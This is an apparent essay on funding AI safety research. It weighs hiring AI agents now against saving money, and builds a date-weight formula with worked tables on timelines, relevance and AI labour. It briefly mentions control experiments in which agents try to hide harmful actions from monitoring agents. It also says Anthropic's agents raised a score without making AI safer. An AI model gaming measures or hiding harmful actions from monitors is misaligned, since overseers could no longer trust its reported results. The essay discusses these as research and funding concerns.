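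Besides hiring people now or AI systems in 2030, funders can hire AI systems today. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a proposal from someone at the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls for funders to spend $1–50 billion a year on safety over two to three years, much of it on AI labour. At the $22 an hour that Anthropic's April agents cost, $100 million would pay for about 2,300 agent-years of 2,000 hours each.

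The money would come in stages. A team might first get $5 million, including $3 million for computing, to show that its method finds more safety problems as spending increases. If the method works, the funder would add $14 million, then another $108 million if the results keep improving. The third payment could follow the second within a few months. The most obvious uses are monitoring and control, where one group of AI agents can try to hide harmful actions while another tries to catch them. The proposal presents conceptual research as a less certain use, because current models seem to produce an answer without trying hard to find a good one.

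Teams could improve the score without making AI safer, as Anthropic's agents did. The proposal acknowledges this risk and would stop funding a programme whose measure keeps failing. One reader wanted a higher standard, arguing that $100 million was a noticeable share of all the money available for reducing AI risk, so success on the measure should mean solving a noticeable share of the problem. The reply was that funders could pay for such grants without cutting anything else.

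MacAskill might support some of these grants. Carol N quotes him as saying that the best use of money now is often whatever lets a donor give more, faster and more effectively "at that crucial point in time". Carol N mostly agrees, but thinks ordinary grants do this too, because new organisations take years to work out what to do and earn trust. A team that has already spent $14 million on AI labour, and learned which of its measures agents can game, will be much better prepared to spend $100 million in crunch time than one that has only saved the money.

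## A date weight built from its parts

The comparisons between giving now and saving took the date weight as given, usually from the Center for AI Safety's 20% rate. A funder can instead calculate it from the effects that earlier models treat one at a time. Let p(T) be the probability of a deadline at T, and ρ(t, T) the relevance to that deadline of research done at t. K(T) is the stakes, meaning how good the future would be if people avoided disaster, and R(T) is total effort. With a payoff lag of k years, the value of a research-year at t is

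V(t) = sum of p(T) × ρ(t, T) × K(T) / R(T) over all deadlines T later than t + k,

and the date weight is V(t)/V(0). If the work also leads other people to do x(s) extra research-years in each later year s, its full value is

V(t) + sum of x(s) × V(s).

This formula combines earlier models and is not a published standard. It is closest to the direct model in which Cotton-Barratt multiplied probability by relevance and divided by total effort. That model compared two AI arrival dates for work done in 2015. This formula also varies the date of the work, and it takes the stakes from Forethought's analysis.

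The probabilities in Cotton-Barratt's appendix are absolute, so they already allow for the chance that some other disaster comes first. Total effort counts only relevant work, so if research from 2027 keeps a tenth of its value for a 2043 deadline, it should also count for a tenth in the total before 2043. The appendix also has a factor for uncertainty about each problem's difficulty. If the difficulty of one problem could span six orders of magnitude and that of another only three, this factor would change their relative value by at most a factor of 2, so the formula above leaves it out.

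### The three deadlines again

This example reuses the earlier deadlines at the end of 2028, 2033 and 2043, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and total effort of 10,000, 25,000 and 100,000 research-years. It assumes for now that the stakes are the same in each case and that people use results at once. The last three columns give the relevance of research done in each year, and these values are also invented.

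| Deadline | Probability ÷ effort (× 100,000) | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 3.0 | 1 | – | – |
| End of 2033 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1 | – |
| End of 2043 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Value of a research-year** | | **3.64** | **1.32** | **0.24** |
| **Date weight** | | **1** | **0.36** | **0.07** |

The value for 2027, for example, is 3.0 × 1 + 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 3.64. The weights fall by about 29% a year, whether measured up to 2030 or 2035.

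Without the relevance figures, the weights were 0.35 and 0.09, so nearsightedness hardly matters here. It removes a fifth of the value of research in 2027, but 82% of what is left comes from the 2028 deadline, which is too close for the research to become obsolete.

If the deadline is certain to be the end of 2043, only the relevance figures in that row count, and the weights become 1, 3 and 6. Later research is then worth more. Ord reached the same conclusion about specific research in 2014, when experts expected human-level AI around 2043.

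That conclusion requires a lot of certainty about the deadline, though. Suppose the deadline is probably 2043 but has a small chance of being the end of 2028. A 2% chance of the early deadline makes research in 2027 as valuable as research in 2030, and a 5% chance makes it as valuable as research in 2035. The early deadline has such a large effect because only a tenth as many research-years will have gone into the problem by then as by 2043, and research from 2027 is fully relevant to it.

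A planner who used only the median deadline, which is 2033 in the example, would get a third answer, with weights of 1, 2 and 0. Research in 2030 would seem twice as valuable as research in 2027, but it is actually worth about a third as much.

### How much the forecast matters

For this purpose, the most useful disagreement among published forecasts is about the next two years. The table below varies the probability of the 2028 deadline, scales the other two probabilities to fit, and keeps the rest of the example the same. The probabilities are rough readings of forecasts from 2026, and the forecasters were predicting different milestones. Kokotajlo appears twice, with the 28% that Ord reported in March and the figure of more than 50% from the November debate with Erdil.

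| Forecaster | Chance of the 2028 deadline | Weight in 2030 | Weight in 2035 | Yearly discount to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | 0.93 | 0.17 | 2% |
| Greenblatt | 25% | 0.44 | 0.08 | 24% |
| Kokotajlo, March | 28% | 0.39 | 0.07 | 27% |
| Kokotajlo, November | 50% | 0.17 | 0.03 | 44% |

So someone who accepts Ord's forecast could value research in 2027 and 2030 almost equally. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, one research-year in 2027 is worth about 2.5 in 2030, and on the November forecast almost six. The Center's 20% is close to what Greenblatt's forecast implies, but the match is partly luck because it depends on the invented figures for effort and relevance.

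A funder who can't choose between forecasts can get the correct date weight by averaging the value of research across the forecasts for each year, then dividing one year's average by the other's. Suppose the funder gives even odds to the original three-deadline forecast and to a forecast that the deadline is certain to be 2043. Research in 2027 is worth 3.64 units on the first forecast and 0.1 on the second, an average of 1.87. Research in 2035 is worth 0.24 and 0.6, an average of 0.42. The correct weight for 2035 is therefore 0.42/1.87 = 0.22. Averaging the two forecasts' weights for 2035, which are 0.07 and 6, would wrongly give about 3.

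Cotton-Barratt notes in an appendix footnote that what matters is the ratio of the expected values, not the expected value of the ratio. The same applies to fixed rates. Averaging the weights for discounts of 20% and −20% gave 2.2 for an eight-year delay, but this is right only if research today is worth the same in both cases. Here, high discounts go with early deadlines, so research today is worth much more in the high-discount case and the true weight is lower than 2.2.

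### Adding AI labour, stakes and a payoff lag

Suppose AI systems do ten times as much research as people before the 2033 and 2043 deadlines, and none before the 2028 deadline. If their work adds to human research, total effort is 11 times as high in the two later cases. If people's ability to direct and judge AI research is the bottleneck, as in the multiplicative model, the value of human research doesn't change. The table also shows the effects of different stakes and of a payoff lag, each applied separately to the original example.

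| Change to the example | Value in 2027 | Weight in 2030 | Weight in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| AI labour, additive | 3.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| AI labour, multiplicative | 3.64 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Taylor's stakes | 3.80 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| MacAskill's stakes | 3.97 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Two-year payoff lag | 0.64 | 2.1 | 0.38 |

Additive AI labour removes only 16% of the value of research in 2027, but nearly all the value of later human research. This difference depends on when the AI labour arrives. If AI systems also did ten times as much research as people before the 2028 deadline, every value would fall by the same factor of 11 and the weights would return to 0.36 and 0.07. An evaluator therefore has to estimate how much more AI labour there will be before late deadlines than before early ones, not just the total.

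A funder who gives even odds to the additive and multiplicative models should use a weight of about 0.2 for 2030. Deciding which model fits each kind of research would be better, because agents already do well on problems with automatic scoring and much worse on open-ended ones.

The stakes matter less. Taylor and MacAskill estimated the value of the future if full automation arrives by 2027, 2035 or 2045. The table applies their figures to the nearest deadlines, with the 2028 stakes set to 1. In Forethought's framework, adjusting for the value of the future is right for work that makes an AI takeover less likely. For work that improves the future if there is no takeover, K(T) should instead be the probability of avoiding one, which is probably higher for later deadlines.

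A payoff lag can make a project more valuable if it is done later. With a two-year lag, a project done at the start of 2027 misses the 2028 deadline and loses 82% of its value. Delaying it until 2030 loses no more value to lateness, because it would still be in time for the other two deadlines, and researchers will know more by then. Its weight in 2030 is therefore 2.1, relative to 2027. Anyone with a choice would get more value from doing quick projects in 2027 and this one in 2030. The slow project is worth 0.18 of a quick 2027 research-year if done in 2027, and 0.36 if done in 2030.

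This result comes from having only three possible deadlines. With a smooth distribution, some deadlines would fall between 2029 and 2032, and a delayed project would miss them. Still, an evaluator who applies the same date weight to experiments and long conceptual projects could put the work in the wrong order.

### Programmes that create later research

At the original weights, a year of work in 2027 that produces no results of its own has to lead to 2.8 extra research-years in 2030, or 15 in 2035, to match a year of research in 2027. If an hour of movement-building in 2027 produced a hundred later hours, as Ord guessed it might, and they all came in 2035, those hours would be worth 6.6 hours of research in 2027. They would be worth only 0.7 hours if the new people did work that AI agents could also do, as in the additive case. Field-building can therefore produce many hours of later work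 and still be worth less than direct research if it trains people for tasks that AI agents could do.

The toy programme in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, with its ten undergraduates who each have a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, shows how to apply the weights to students. Suppose the 2030 weight holds from 2029, when they start research, to 2033, and the 2035 weight from 2034 to 2043. The programme's benefit is then

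10 × 0.02 × (5 × 0.36 + 10 × 0.07) = 0.5 QARYs,

close to the 0.6 that the 20% rate gives. If the deadline is certain to be 2043, the benefit rises to 15 QARYs.

Longer timelines hardly change the programme's value. In the units of the tables, it is 1.8 on the original forecast and 1.5 if the deadline is certain to be 2043. Its value in QARYs rises 30-fold because QARYs measure research relative to research done today, which is worth 1/36 as much if AI can't arrive before 2043. This doesn't affect comparisons between programmes on one forecast, but a funder comparing values across forecasts should first convert QARYs back into V(t).

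### Counting the same effect twice

It is easy to count one effect twice in a model with many factors. The Center's 20% rate already includes neglect, and perhaps some timeline risk. Multiplying the weights above by 0.8 a year would lower the 2030 weight from 0.36 to 0.19 and raise the yearly discount from 29% to 43%.

The rate also includes early researchers' influence on a field's later growth, which belongs in the formula's x(s). Someone who uses the 20% rate and then adds the later research-years a programme creates is probably counting part of this growth twice.

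Leverage multipliers overlap with both relevance and total effort. Levin argues for them in Multiplier partly because people can aim more precisely at a near date, but ρ(t, T) already accounts for this, just as R(T) already accounts for neglect. Adding Levin's multipliers of 3, 1 and 1/3 to the example lowers the 2030 weight to 0.13. Replacing both total effort and relevance with the multipliers gives about a third for 2030 and a tenth for 2035, close to the original 0.36 and 0.07. The multipliers are therefore a reasonable shortcut for someone who doesn't want to estimate the other two factors.

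Discount rates borrowed from spending models also need checking for double counting. Cook and Corlouer suggest raising their discount rate as a rough way to allow for other people's research, which might solve the problem first and make the funder's own research redundant. A funder who uses that raised rate shouldn't also divide by everybody's total effort. Their default rate of 2% a year covers other catastrophes, so it should be applied only to a forecast that ignores them. In that case, it would lower the 40% chance of a 2043 deadline to about 29%.

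AI labour can also be counted twice. Better tools make an old result easier to reproduce, which is one reason its relevance might fall. But if R(T) already counts the same tools as AI research, the evaluator should lower relevance only for other reasons, such as a change in how companies build AI.

A reader of *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* asked whether current safety research is mainly a way to train researchers, and the author answered that both the training and the results seem important. An evaluator who agrees can count the training in x(s), but should then judge relevance by the results alone.

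### Building a research-year model

An evaluator can replace the fixed 20% discount in the Center's formula for QARYs with the new weights and leave the other factors unchanged. These include the Center's relevance weights, which can stay because they compare topics. The date weights should differ between kinds of work.

At a minimum, the model should separate research that agents can do from research they can't, and quick projects from slow ones. Policy work may need its own rows. Delaney expects policy work inside AI companies to matter on very short timelines, US government policy on nearly all timelines, and policy in China and in middle powers mainly on medium and long ones. Suppose policy work in China does nothing for a 2028 deadline but is fully relevant to the other two deadlines whenever people do it. With the example's probabilities and effort, the weight on that work would stay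 at 1 until the end of 2033 and then fall to 0.25.

Fields also grow at different speeds. The technical field grew by 26% a year between 2022 and 2025, and non-technical work by 71%, according to Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). If this growth continued and the deadline had a 4% chance of arriving each year, each year of delay would reduce the value of technical research by 24% and of non-technical research by 44%. Some of the measured growth may come from better counting, and a field can't grow by 71% a year for long.

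The model should use a whole distribution for timelines, which a few numbers are enough to describe. In the discussion of Ord's essay, one reader proposed reporting the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, while another doubted that most people could follow even three. An evaluator can follow all five and should always ask for the 5th, because the quartiles alone would not show a small chance of a very early deadline, which can reverse the result.

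The model should include a payoff lag for each programme and define whether that lag starts when the funder pays, when the research begins or when it ends. For a student programme, the years of study should count towards the dates of the research, and k should include only the time from research to use.

Results should also appear at several fixed rates, for readers who don't accept the built-up weights. Rates of −20%, 0%, 20% and 45% would cover the forecasts above and the view that later research is worth more. Marking the rate at which one programme overtakes another would help, since a funder can act on that without agreeing on the exact rate. The built-up weights should still appear beside the fixed rates, because no fixed rate can reproduce a weight that rises to 2.1 in 2030 and falls to 0.38 by 2035.

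The Center tested its student model by changing several less controversial inputs, such as job prospects and fixed costs. Only one change moved any programme's cost-effectiveness by a factor of about three or more. In the examples above, the weight for 2035 ranges from 0.01 to 6, so date weights deserve at least as much testing as everything else in such a model.

Readers also need to see where each number comes from. One reader of the Center's student evaluation asked which inputs came from the Center's own views and which from evidence the programmes had collected. Others couldn't work out why funding one scientist for one year produced 84 QARYs. The Center had assumed a scientist with ten times the average ability, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, then subtracted a little for discounting within the year and for productivity. A reader who looked for the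 tenfold ability in the published parameter files found only values of 1. The Center calls its assumptions first-pass guesses and says it made most of them after "a short moment of thought".

A model that uses the combined formula could label its inputs like this:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Size of the field so far | Measured, but incompletely |
| Future growth of the field | Extrapolation |
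| Probability of each deadline | Expert judgement, with a track record only on short-range questions |
| Payoff lag | Measurable for past projects, usually guessed |
| Later research-years created | Surveys, mostly without comparison groups |
| AI labour | Measured on some tasks, guessed for future years |
| Additive or multiplicative | Judgement for each kind of work |
| Relevance | Guess |
| Stakes | Guess |
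| Returns falling as 1/R | Theoretical argument, not measured |

Even the best of these numbers are uncertain. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical organisations grows by 24% a year, slightly faster than the number of staff, but we can't tell from its curves when growth will slow. The assumption about returns matters more. If the value of a research-year fell as 1/√R, the weights in the main example would be 0.56 and 0.19 instead of 0.36 and 0.07.

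Relevance is the factor with the least evidence. Cook and Corlouer asked what share of current research on language models would still be useful if AGI didn't come until 2050, and guessed 1% to 30%. They converted this into a yearly loss over 38 years, although 2050 was only 28 years away when they wrote. Over 28 years, the loss is about 4–15% a year, so the 3% they used in the model was lower than their guess implied. The relevance figures in the main example correspond to losses of 6–13% a year, which is within the corrected range, but that range still rests on a single guess.

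Evaluators could collect better evidence with fairly little effort by taking a random sample of safety papers from 2023 and asking people who work on current models which results they still use, which they would have to redo, and how long that would take with today's agents. This would show how well research holds up after three years, which is much shorter than the gap to a 2043 deadline but longer than the gap between research done in 2027 and the deadline that accounts for most of its value.
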